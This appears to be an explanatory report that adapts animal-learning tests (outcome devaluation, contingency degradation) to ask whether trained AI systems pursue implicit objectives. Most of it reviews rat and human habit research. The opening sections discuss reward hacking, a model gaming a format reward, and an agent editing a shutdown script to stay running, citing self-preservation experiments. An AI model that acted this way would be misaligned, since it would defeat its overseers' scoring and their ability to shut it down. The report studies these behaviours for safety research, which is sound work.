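# Testing whether an AI system pursues implicit objectives: methods from animal learning and their use on trained models

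## What it means to act for an outcome

In the psychology of learning, a goal-directed action is one that an animal performs because it represents the action as causing some outcome and currently values that outcome. An outcome is the event an action produces, such as the food a rat gets for pressing a lever. A habit is a response that a cue triggers, whatever the outcome is now worth to the animal. Psychologists have built experiments that distinguish the two, first in animals and later in people. Researchers in AI safety now face much the same problem with neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. When a network reliably brings something about, the researchers need to find out whether it acts in order to bring that thing about.

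When a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, the everyday explanation is that it believes pressing will bring food and it desires the food (an example used in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020). Another explanation needs neither the belief nor the desire. On this account, each delivery of food after a press strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, until seeing the lever was enough to set off the movement without any thought of food.

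Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The layout varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the network became good at reaching it. Its success in these mazes fits equally well with pursuing the cheese, pursuing the corner, or having learned many responses to particular forks and walls that happened to add up to a route. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. This is strong evidence that the network wasn't pursuing the cheese, but it leaves open whether the network was steering for the corner or its turns just happened to lead there.

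The same difficulty arises outside mazes. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that an action may come from goal-directed control, habit or both together, which makes its source hard to infer from overt behaviour. Psychologists already faced this problem in the first half of the twentieth century, when Edward Tolman disagreed with those who explained learning by links between stimuli and responses. He argued that a rat in a maze learns where the food is, not just a string of movements. A rat that has learned either one runs the familiar maze equally well, so Tolman's followers had to start the rat from a new place to get different predictions from the two ideas.

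### The belief and desire criteria

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that an animal's behaviour should meet before anyone explains it by beliefs and desires. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on a representation that the action causes the outcome. The desire criterion requires it to depend on the outcome's current value to the animal. Sanne de Wit and Dickinson used the same criteria in 2009 to define goal-directed action. Bernhard Hommel's paper *GOALIATH* has a looser version, which requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome and has some sort of wanting.

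An animal acts for an outcome only if its knowledge that the action brings the outcome and its desire for the outcome both cause the action. A rat could know that the lever brings food, and want food, and still press out of habit, just as a person who knows the office has moved can drive to the old address. The knowledge and the desire must also combine in a way that makes sense of the action, which Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, call a rational interaction between the two. A dog's expectation of dinner may well cause it to drool, but drooling is not a way of getting dinner. Heyes and Dickinson accept that beliefs and desires can cause responses of this kind, but they object that nobody has offered a way to distinguish such responses, from behaviour alone, from those whose causes have no content. They therefore confine the test to actions that would be sensible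 if the animal had the belief and the desire in question.

Both criteria yield predictions. If the rat presses the lever because pressing causes food and food is worth having, it should press less when either stops being true.

Experiments that break the link between action and outcome bear on the belief criterion. The quantity they change is the contingency, meaning how much more likely the outcome is when the animal performs the action than when it does not:

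ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a typical procedure in which a rat first learns to press a lever for pellets and then gets the same pellets whether or not it presses. This lowers ΔP, the difference between the probability of a pellet with a press and without one, and goal-directed animals press less. Means-end tasks also bear on whether the subject believes its action will lead to the outcome, because it must use an intermediate step or object to reach that outcome, and a practised response to a familiar cue is not enough.

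Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. After training, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, away from the lever, and then checks whether the rat presses less. The procedure also tests the belief criterion, though less directly, because a rat that no longer wants pellets has no reason to press less unless something in it connects pressing with pellets.

A change in behaviour is stronger evidence of goal-directed control than a lack of change is of habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that sensitivity to devaluation and to a degraded contingency can confirm goal-directed control, but psychologists have no established test that detects a habit positively. They usually infer a habit when behaviour doesn't change, though it may stay the same for other reasons, such as the rat still liking the pellets. Heyes and Dickinson accept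 that behaviour may survive the manipulation either because the belief or desire is absent or because the experimenter manipulated the wrong variable. They deny that any single experiment settles the matter and defend their criteria as practically useful, which seems suitably modest.

Evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so even a mindless reaction will look rational there. An experimenter can distinguish it from goal-directed action only where actions and outcomes are related in some unusual way. This argument applies almost unchanged to machines. Training fits a network to its training tasks, so we should expect good behaviour on those tasks from any successfully trained network, whether or not it is goal-directed.

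### Training, reward and frozen weights

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the strength of each connection a "weight" and describes training as adjusting the weights to improve the network's performance. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand. Together they determine the network's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each situation s.

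There are different ways of telling the training algorithm what counts as better. In supervised learning it has the right answer for every example. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the image classifier AlexNet to illustrate this: the network guesses what a picture shows, the algorithm compares the guess with the correct label, and the weights shift a little towards the label. In reinforcement learning there is no right answer to copy. The system acts, its action affects what it observes next, and the algorithm gets a number called the reward. Training then looks for a policy with a high expected total of rewards over time,

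E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. Since the total includes later rewards, training can strengthen an action that earns nothing at the time but opens the way to a reward ten steps on.

The word "reward" can mislead readers who come from psychology. For the rat, the pellet is both the outcome of pressing and the thing that strengthens pressing. For the maze network, the outcome and the reward are separate. The cheese is a patch of pixels on a screen, while the reward is a number sent to the training algorithm, which changes the weights to make the actions that led to it more probable. The network receives only the picture. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a form of search over policies. Such a search can end at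 any policy that scores well, and that policy might contain a representation of cheese or of reward, but need not.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a hypothetical robot with a circuit that runs a particular grabbing routine whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training will strengthen the circuit, although nothing in it refers to a clean floor. The essay contrasts this circuit with an "X-seeker", a pattern inside the system that favours whatever actions it believes will lead to X. Training would also strengthen a seeker of clean floors, because it too would grab the trash and earn reward.

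When training stops, developers usually freeze the network's weights, so later events don't change its policy. Rats are never frozen in this way, because they keep learning during a test. A system with frozen weights can still respond to events, as language models do. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, where the reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. After this training, the model's reply still depends on its context, which is the text in front of it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) lists three things that determine a reply: the weights, the context and a random draw among the options those leave open. Starting a new conversation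 clears the context but doesn't change the weights.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add software that runs some of that text as commands, for example to search the web, run a program or edit a file, and that adds the results to the context. The model reads the results and issues its next command. Schulz and Scheuber use the word "agent" only for machines that act over several steps and whose earlier actions affect their later inputs. The model's actions then have outcomes in the same sense as the rat's, such as a program that now passes its tests or a grader that approves the work.

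Butlin would go further and say that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, because training selects the system's outputs for their contribution to later reward. AlexNet, by contrast, has only a function, as a heart does. This is a reasonable way to distinguish agents from other things, but it requires less than the belief and desire criteria do. A rat's habit of pressing a lever has the same kind of history. The pressing became automatic because it used to bring food, and it may continue after the rat has stopped wanting food.

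### Implicit objectives

An implicit objective is an outcome that a trained system acts to bring about although nobody wrote it into the system or its instructions. "Acts to bring about" has the strict meaning given above, so the action must depend on the system's representation that the action causes the outcome and on the outcome's current value to the system. The outcome could be as modest and immediate as getting a program to run without an error message. It could also be one that the system's makers wanted. If the maze network had learned to pursue cheese, reaching the cheese would have been an implicit objective that its makers had hoped for.

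An objective given as an instruction can be read in the context, as when a user tells an agent to find the cheapest flight and it looks for cheap flights. This report is about agents that also steer towards something the user never mentioned, such as answers that will please whoever checks them.

The reward used in training is not an implicit objective either, although people often talk as if it were. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to optimise. They stress that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it pursues that reward. They compare this to humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive fitness but who mostly care about things like food and love. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes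 a case in which developers reward a model partly for correct answers and partly for putting the final answer in a box. If the problems are too hard for the model, boxing is the only reward it can get, so it soon boxes everything while its accuracy stays near zero. The guide describes this as the model chasing the format reward, which may credit the model with an objective it doesn't have. The model may represent boxes as earning something, or the end of a solution may have become a cue for drawing a box. The format reward would rise in the same way in both cases.

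Side effects are harder to separate out. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews experiments in which models behaved as if to preserve themselves, in some cases after researchers had told them they would soon be shut down. It concludes that such behaviour can appear as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, without a survival drive. The conclusion is sensible, but "side effect" covers two different situations. Suppose a script is due to switch an agent off halfway through a batch of problems. If the agent edits the script because it represents the switch-off as preventing the rest of the batch, staying on is an implicit objective, though only as a means to finishing, and it should lapse when the batch is done. If the agent overwrites the script by accident while tidying a folder, staying on is just a side effect, because it played no part in producing the action. An experimenter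 could distinguish the two cases by arranging that editing the script no longer keeps the agent running. The agent should then stop editing the script deliberately, but it would still tidy the folder as before.

Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system pursues a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it describes, and is not an objective measure. One of its reasons is that the same goal can be specified more or less finely, and it is hard to see what would decide between "reach the corner" and "reach the corner by an open path". This makes it hard to name a system's goal exactly. It is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether an action changes when a particular outcome loses its value or stops following from the action, because an experimenter's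 answer to that question can be right or wrong.

The distinction also matters in practice, because a habit and a goal predict different behaviour once circumstances change. A rat that presses a lever out of habit will keep pressing even when it would no longer eat the food, while a goal-directed rat will stop. If the lever is jammed while the goal-directed rat still wants the food, it may look for another way to get it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about reward hacking, in which an AI model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model might do this because it seeks reward, or because training left it with a set of tricks that happened to score well. Both kinds of model would cheat in the same training tasks. But a competent reward-seeker has a reason to look for new opportunities to get reward, including by methods nobody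 has seen before, and a model with only a set of tricks is much less likely to find them. A habit can still do harm wherever its cue appears, even after the payoff is removed.

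## Outcome devaluation in animals

An outcome devaluation experiment has four steps. The experimenter trains a rat to perform an action for food, makes the food unattractive while the rat has no opportunity to perform the action, lets the rat perform the action again without delivering any food, and checks that the rat refuses the food. If the experimenter leaves out a step, a rat with only a habit might perform the action less often and a goal-directed rat might not, which makes the result hard to interpret.

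### The procedure and its controls

During training, usually only some presses earn food. The later test withholds food altogether, and a rat that has had a pellet for every press soon stops pressing. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that experimenters therefore need intermittent reward to get enough presses to measure. This makes it hard to study habits that are rewarded every time, like reaching for a light switch.

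Experimenters usually devalue the food by illness or by satiety. In the illness method, the rat eats the food and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. After one or more pairings, it refuses that food. In the satiety method, the rat eats as much of the food as it likes shortly before the test. For example, the rats in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* had access to 15 grams of either grain pellets or sucrose pellets for an hour. Satiety wears off, so an experimenter can test the same rat again on another day after filling it up with the other food.

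With either method, the lever stays out of reach while the food loses its value. If the rat pressed, ate and then fell ill, the illness might directly weaken the link between the lever and pressing, as a punishment would, and even a habit would fade. Without the lever, the rat can connect the illness with the food but not with pressing, so to press less later it has to combine this with what it learned earlier, that pressing produces the food.

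The experimenter then returns the lever but delivers no food, which psychologists call an extinction test. If presses still produced the food, a rat pressing out of habit would get something disgusting each time and soon learn to stop. An experiment by Turner and Balleine shows how this could mislead experimenters. Their rats worked for sucrose pellets, and some then acquired an aversion to the pellets through lithium chloride while others received harmless salt injections. Both groups pressed about equally in the extinction test. When the experimenters began delivering pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others, so a test that delivered pellets would have made them look goal-directed.

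During an extinction test, the rat notices that no food is coming and presses less whether or not it still wants the food, so the difference between the two cases shrinks. Watson and colleagues warn that researchers can therefore bias the result by choosing how many minutes to analyse. Goal-directed control is more likely to be found with a short window than with a long one.

Checking that the rat refuses the food matters most when pressing has not declined, because the devaluation may have failed. Experimenters may offer the food in a separate cage and measure how much the rat eats. Or they may end the session with a phase in which presses earn food again, as in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, argue that devaluation by illness is often incomplete,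 because a rat can stop eating the food before its aversion is complete. They also object to treating the pressing that remains after devaluation as a habit. A rat might press a few more times to find out whether the lever still produces nothing.

### The experiments of Adams and Dickinson

In the early 1980s, many psychologists held that what a rat learns about pressing a lever does not include the food it earns. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this with hungry rats that pressed a lever for one food and received another regardless of whether they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food.

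Both the experimental and control rats fell ill and came to dislike a food they had eaten during training, so any lasting weakness or general loss of appetite should have affected both groups equally. In the extinction test, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control rats, which were averse to the free food. This happened whether the two foods came on separate days of training or alternated within each session. Further tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had evidently learned which food the lever produced.

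Adams followed this in 1982 with an experiment on practice, summarised in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011). Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500 before Adams devalued the food for part of each group. After 100 presses, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less in extinction than rats without one. After 500, the aversion made no difference, and the rats kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted. This became the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

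### Two actions in one animal

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla developed a design in 1985 that makes the comparison within each rat. The rat learns two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, each of which earns a different food. The experimenter devalues one of the foods, then lets the rat choose between the lever and the chain while neither delivers food. If the rat is queasy or sluggish, or has come to dislike the box, it should do less of both actions. It should specifically avoid the action that earned the devalued food only if it knows which action earns which food.

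A simple way to score the test is to divide the responses for the devalued food by all responses:

devaluation ratio = devalued / (devalued + valued)

Suppose a rat presses the lever and pulls the chain 12 times a minute each. After the experimenter devalues the lever's food, the rat presses 4 times a minute and still pulls 12 times. The ratio of devalued responses to total responses is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25. If illness had just made the rat sluggish, both rates might have dropped to 4, and the ratio would be 4 / 8 = 0.5, which means no sensitivity to the devaluation. Some papers, such as *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, use a different index that subtracts the devalued responses from the valued ones before dividing by the total. The rat in the first case would score (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5 on that index, where 0 means no sensitivity, so readers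 need to know which formula a paper uses to interpret its scores.

Rescorla (1990), in *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, used this design to see how much detail rats learn about an outcome. Sixteen thirsty rats earned slightly bitter water from either a lever or a chain, and slightly sour water from the other. In each of three cycles, they then received one flavour followed by lithium chloride and, in a separate session, the other flavour without it. By the third cycle they drank all of the safe water and refused the other after a single lick. In a ten-minute extinction test, 34% of their responses were for the devalued flavour, compared with 50% at the end of training.

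The raw difference between the two response rates fell just short of statistical significance, mainly because individual rats had started out preferring the lever or the chain, but the shift from each rat's starting preference was clear. A rat that had always favoured the chain could score 0.25 even if the devaluation had no effect on it, so the ratio should be compared with a baseline from training.

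The flavours had no detectable effect on how fast the rats responded in training, so their behaviour gave no sign that they had learned which action produced bitter water and which produced sour. Rescorla also tried raising a flavour's value by serving it with sugar. The rats came to favour the action that had earned that flavour, but only late in four days of testing. He was more cautious about this result because his apparatus gave him no separate way to check that the rats had come to like the flavour more.

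### What promotes habit

The schedule of reward, like the amount of practice, affects how soon habits form. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. If one press in ten produces a pellet on average, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its food from one pellet a minute to two. On an interval schedule, the first press after a delay produces food. If the delay averages a minute, a rat that presses steadily gets roughly one pellet a minute at either speed. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) notes that interval schedules can produce habits even without extended training.

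Dickinson proposes that behaviour stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much food it gets. Interval schedules weaken that correlation. Long practice may weaken it too, because a well-practised rat presses at such a steady rate that it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

Habits also form more readily when only one action is available. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats with two or more actions, each earning a different food, stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Peter Holland suggested in 2004 that getting several foods keeps a rat attending to what each one is like, whereas a rat that only ever gets one food may come to represent it only as something good. Learning to dislike the food's taste would then not reduce the action that earns it, because the rat's representation of the food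 would not include its taste.

Kosaki and Dickinson tested this in 2010 by giving two groups of rats extensive training with similar amounts of the same two foods. One group earned both foods by separate actions, and the other earned one and got the other free. Only the rats that earned both foods remained sensitive to devaluation, which suggests that choice matters, not just variety. But rats might process free food differently from food they earn. Klossek and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of preschool children, who touched pictures on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. All the children earned both cartoons, but some trained with both pictures on the screen and others with one at a time. After the children had seen one cartoon too often, only those who had trained with both pictures responded less for it than for the other.

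Having a choice of actions may not prevent habits when a separate stimulus signals each action. Turner and Balleine trained rats with two levers, each signalled by a different stimulus. The rats pressed the correct lever for each stimulus, but their pressing was insensitive to devaluation. Watson and colleagues suggest that most two-lever experiments lack such signals, leaving few stimuli that could come to trigger a habit.

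Extended training is the best-known cause of habit but also the least dependable. Watson and colleagues report that researchers have had difficulty replicating Adams's result with ratio schedules. Attempts to produce habits by overtraining people have often failed as well. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just had access to it, and this was as true after at least 100 training sessions as after 50. Individual rats varied a good deal, however, with some becoming more sensitive to devaluation over time and others less. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found the reverse of the usual order, with rats insensitive after two or eight sessions and sensitive after sixteen.

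Habits can also form very quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box to signal the start of each trial, and the rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive. Thrailkill, Bouton and colleagues, by contrast, trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone and found them still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about a thousand rewarded presses. These rats could earn food in only about half of the tones. Other rats, which could earn food in every tone, formed a habit after the same number of rewarded presses. The researchers suggest that an animal stops attending to its behavior once the reward becomes certain. The difference between the two groups is a problem for the idea that repetition alone makes a habit, and Dickinson's correlation doesn't obviously predict it either.

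Some of the disagreement may come from conditions that experimenters don't consider part of the training. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* found that in mice the severity of food restriction mattered at least as much as the schedule. The test itself can also disrupt a habit. Bouton and colleagues gave rats with an established habit an unexpected meal of an unrelated food just before the extinction test, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that rats still know the outcome after a habit forms, and that a surprise can bring their behavior back under the control of that knowledge. A rat may therefore pass the test even though it was pressing out of habit the day before. So the length of training is a poor guide to whether an action is habitual, and a single test shows only what controlled the action under that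 test's conditions.

### Incentive learning

A goal-directed rat may not act on a successful devaluation straight away. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then became ill. One bout of illness was enough to create an aversion, but in the extinction test the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime. They seem to have needed to taste the sugar to discover that it had become unpleasant. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns what an outcome is worth to it through direct experience.

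Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls.

Incentive learning also applies to changes in hunger and thirst. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them in extinction when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have relieved their thirst and pellets would not. Other rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

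The test can therefore also mislead when a rat knows what the lever produces but hasn't yet learned that the product is now bad. Such a rat may press as before, and an experimenter who hadn't let it taste the devalued food before the test would wrongly conclude that it was pressing out of habit. Repeatedly pairing the food with illness mostly avoids this problem, because from the second pairing onwards the rat tastes a food that has already made it ill. So does the satiety method, because the rat keeps tasting the food as it fills up.

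Rescorla's experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, seemed to contradict this. After a single pairing of a food with illness, and without tasting that food again, his rats performed the action that had earned it less often. Balleine and colleagues trace the disagreement to a detail of the apparatus. In Balleine and Dickinson's boxes, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food tray after pressing the lever. Panel-pushing declined without any new tasting, but lever-pressing did not. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever was a step closer to eating.

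To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after a session with sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, which was too late to create an aversion. In the next day's extinction test, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats acquired the aversion, and half then tasted the sugar again while the rest had water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers concluded that cues associated with the reward influence actions close to it, while actions further away depend on the value the animal has learned by experience.

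An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows how quickly the response to a cue can change. A small stick occasionally came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and began to shrink from the stick. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without the spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never been short of salt before, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it would now taste good.

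This seems to contradict the sugar-water result, because the rats in that experiment had to learn what a drink was worth in a new bodily state and the rats given salt did not. Salt may be a special case, since a shortage can kill and evolution may have built in the response. But the tasks also differed in a way that fits the results with chained actions. The stick signalled that salt would arrive within seconds, whereas pressing the lever was only the first of several steps towards a drink.

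The salt rats also had no action that produced the outcome, since the spray came during training whatever they did. Their sudden interest in the stick required them to associate it with salt and to have a use for salt, but not to believe that approaching it would bring any. The experiment therefore supports something like the desire criterion but doesn't test the belief criterion. The same could be true of some devaluation effects in ordinary experiments, because a rat might leave a lever alone when the lever has become a cue for a food it dislikes, without representing that pressing causes the food to arrive. Comparing two levers doesn't remove this possibility, because each lever can become a cue for its own food. It is harder to explain an action this way if it declines only after the rat has tasted the devalued food again, since reactions to cues don't seem to need the extra taste.

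## When devaluation tests give the wrong answer in people

Psychologists usually infer a habit when behaviour doesn't change after devaluation, but behaviour would also stay the same if the devaluation had failed. Watson and colleagues add that the subject may be confused, may not have learned which action earns which outcome, or may be trying things out because the rewards have stopped. An experiment with few subjects can also miss a real change.

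For years, psychologists had only one experiment in which long practice made people's actions insensitive to devaluation, and others who repeated it did not find the effect.

### One success and several failures

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the rat procedure for people in a brain scanner. Thirty-two volunteers who had fasted for at least six hours pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips. An abstract image showed which snack was on offer, a marker showed which button to use, and people pressed as often as they liked. Each second, there was a one in ten chance that a snack became available for the next press. Interval schedules of this kind promote habits in rats. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then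 ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test.

The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, while the three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other snack. Both groups' pleasantness ratings for the snack they had eaten fell by similar amounts, so a difference in appetite is unlikely to explain the result. But the groups were small, with 16 people in one and 15 in the other after the researchers dropped an outlier.

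*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. In two of them, people pressed foot pedals to prevent something unpleasant. In one, 74 students avoided electric shocks to either wrist. After 2 or 33 practice trials with each warning signal, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, the students then responded 74% less to that wrist's signal and 2% less to the other's, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. In the other experiment, 72 people avoided a loud noise in either ear, with 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. The overall effect of training came close to statistical significance, but people with 96 trials were no less sensitive to devaluation than people with 4.

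In another experiment, 43 people learned which key to press for each of four logos. They saw two of the logos 160 times over three days and the other two 32 times on the last day. Correct presses earned various kinds of coin. After a supposed stock market crash, some kinds would lose people points instead. People then had one second to respond to each logo or hold back, and they did about equally well with the more practiced pair and the less practiced pair.

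The remaining two experiments copied Tricomi's outside a scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The three-day group in New York averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group 1,897, yet both cut back on the devalued snack to a similar degree. De Wit and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The New York results were about four times as probable if the amount of training made no difference to sensitivity to devaluation as if it did. The researchers are cautious about such null results because much longer practice might still have produced habits. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit.

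De Wit and colleagues also learned from Tricomi about a difference in procedure that the original paper hadn't mentioned. Tricomi told her participants only on the first day that they needn't keep pressing for food they didn't want, while de Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore heard the instruction shortly before the test, and her three-day group heard it two days before. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor, but it could explain Tricomi's result even if her participants hadn't formed a habit.

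Another possible explanation was the scanner, since noise and stress might weaken deliberate control. Two larger studies make this unlikely. Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment in four laboratories and analysed data from 306 people (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, 2022). In one of their five samples, participants lay still on their backs while a speaker played scanner noise. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues tested 123 people in a real scanner (*Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, 2023). Both teams had preregistered their main analysis, meaning they recorded it publicly before seeing the results. Neither found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did.

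### Quick habits or food that people still wanted

In all five of Pool's samples, people on average cut their pressing for the devalued snack more than for the other. That would normally count as goal-directed behaviour, but the average concealed large differences between people. Pool and colleagues gave each person a score based on presses per second before and after devaluation:

score = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

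Someone who keeps pressing three times a second for the valued snack, but drops from three to one for the devalued snack, scores 0 − (−2) = 2. Someone acting purely out of habit should score about zero. In an analysis they had not preregistered, the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for distinct groups among the scores. It put 212 people in a group whose pressing rates changed little or not at all, and 94 in a group that clearly responded to the devaluation. The first group included 68% of those with one day of training and 71% of those with three days.

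Pool and colleagues suggest that most of their participants had formed a habit within the first day, so further training could change little. The interval schedule might explain why the habit formed so quickly. Among the 199 people who completed questionnaires, training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation in those who reported little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people seemed to act out of habit from the start. This finding was also exploratory, and it did not appear in a later experiment that used the same questionnaires.

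Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), who report that experiment in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think many of the apparently habitual people still wanted the food. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned. They might have been saving it for later, pressing out of boredom, or trying for a high score because they thought the experimenter wanted one. Pool and colleagues concede some of this, noting that a key press takes so little effort that people may not have cared whether they earned unwanted snacks. Smokers in an earlier study kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill, apparently because they knew they would want them later.

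Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue from theory that a habit formed in one day should be weaker than one formed over three, and that people who formed rigid habits so fast would get stuck in bad ones. This argument is less persuasive because some rats become insensitive to devaluation after very little training. The more important question is whether the snacks had really lost their value.

Pool's and Gera's teams both used pleasantness ratings to check whether the devaluation had worked, and the ratings fell significantly on average. But the average can fall a long way even if the devaluation fails for some people. Suppose ten people rate a snack at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5 and then eat a bowl of it. Five now rate it at −4, and the other five still rate it at 4. The average has dropped from 4 to 0, yet half the group would happily eat more. If those five keep pressing, an experimenter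 who looks only at the average will conclude that they are acting out of habit. To identify which individuals act out of habit, experimenters therefore need to check that the devaluation worked on each person.

Satiety can also put people off both foods. In Pool's and Gera's studies, ratings of the uneaten snack fell too, and someone who has lost interest in both snacks has no reason to favour either button.

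### Money in place of food

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth equal amounts, and could take home up to €15. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 participants because they had not learned which image went with which prize. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for two blocks on a single day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis, after which one of the prizes would reduce their money, so nobody would want to save it for later as they might an unwanted snack. The students rated how pleasant they found each prize and took an extinction test at their own pace.

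The researchers preregistered the prediction that the amount of training would make no difference, and they found no reliable difference. Both groups pressed much less for the prize that now cost them money. But the Bayes factor in favour of training having no effect was only about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

They had also predicted that the scores would form a single goal-directed group, but the analysis again found two, with 71 people in the more sensitive group and 36 in the less sensitive one. Still, the less sensitive group made up 34% of the sample, compared with 69% in Pool's study, and most of its members scored above zero. The group's average score was about as high as that of the *sensitive* people in the earlier experiments. Longer training also went with more sensitivity, since 77% of the three-day students were in the more sensitive group, compared with 56% of the one-day students.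 This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people form a habit on the first day and keep it.

The researchers had not preregistered the analyses that link apparent habits to failed devaluation. Students in the less sensitive group rated the devalued prize as more pleasant than the others did. Across the whole sample, the more a student preferred the valued prize, the more their pressing changed, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match). Similar analyses of the older data gave 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's. Changes in hunger showed no such relationship, so the effect seems to have depended on whether people had come to like the particular snack less.

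These modest correlations suggest that some apparent habits were really attempts to get something the person still wanted, but they can't establish that most were. Ratings measure wanting only roughly, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. But inattentive people may both rate and press carelessly, which could produce a correlation by itself. The researchers also infer from the ratings that some students misunderstood the instructions. This inference is indirect but reasonable, since anyone who likes a prize that costs them money has probably missed the announcement.

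The researchers also did not run a comparison group with food. The announcement may have prompted students to think about what they were doing, which could partly explain the drop in apparent habits. The researchers reply that some experiments that found an effect of training also told people about the change. Failed devaluation still seems the better explanation for many of the apparent habits, though it may not explain all of them.

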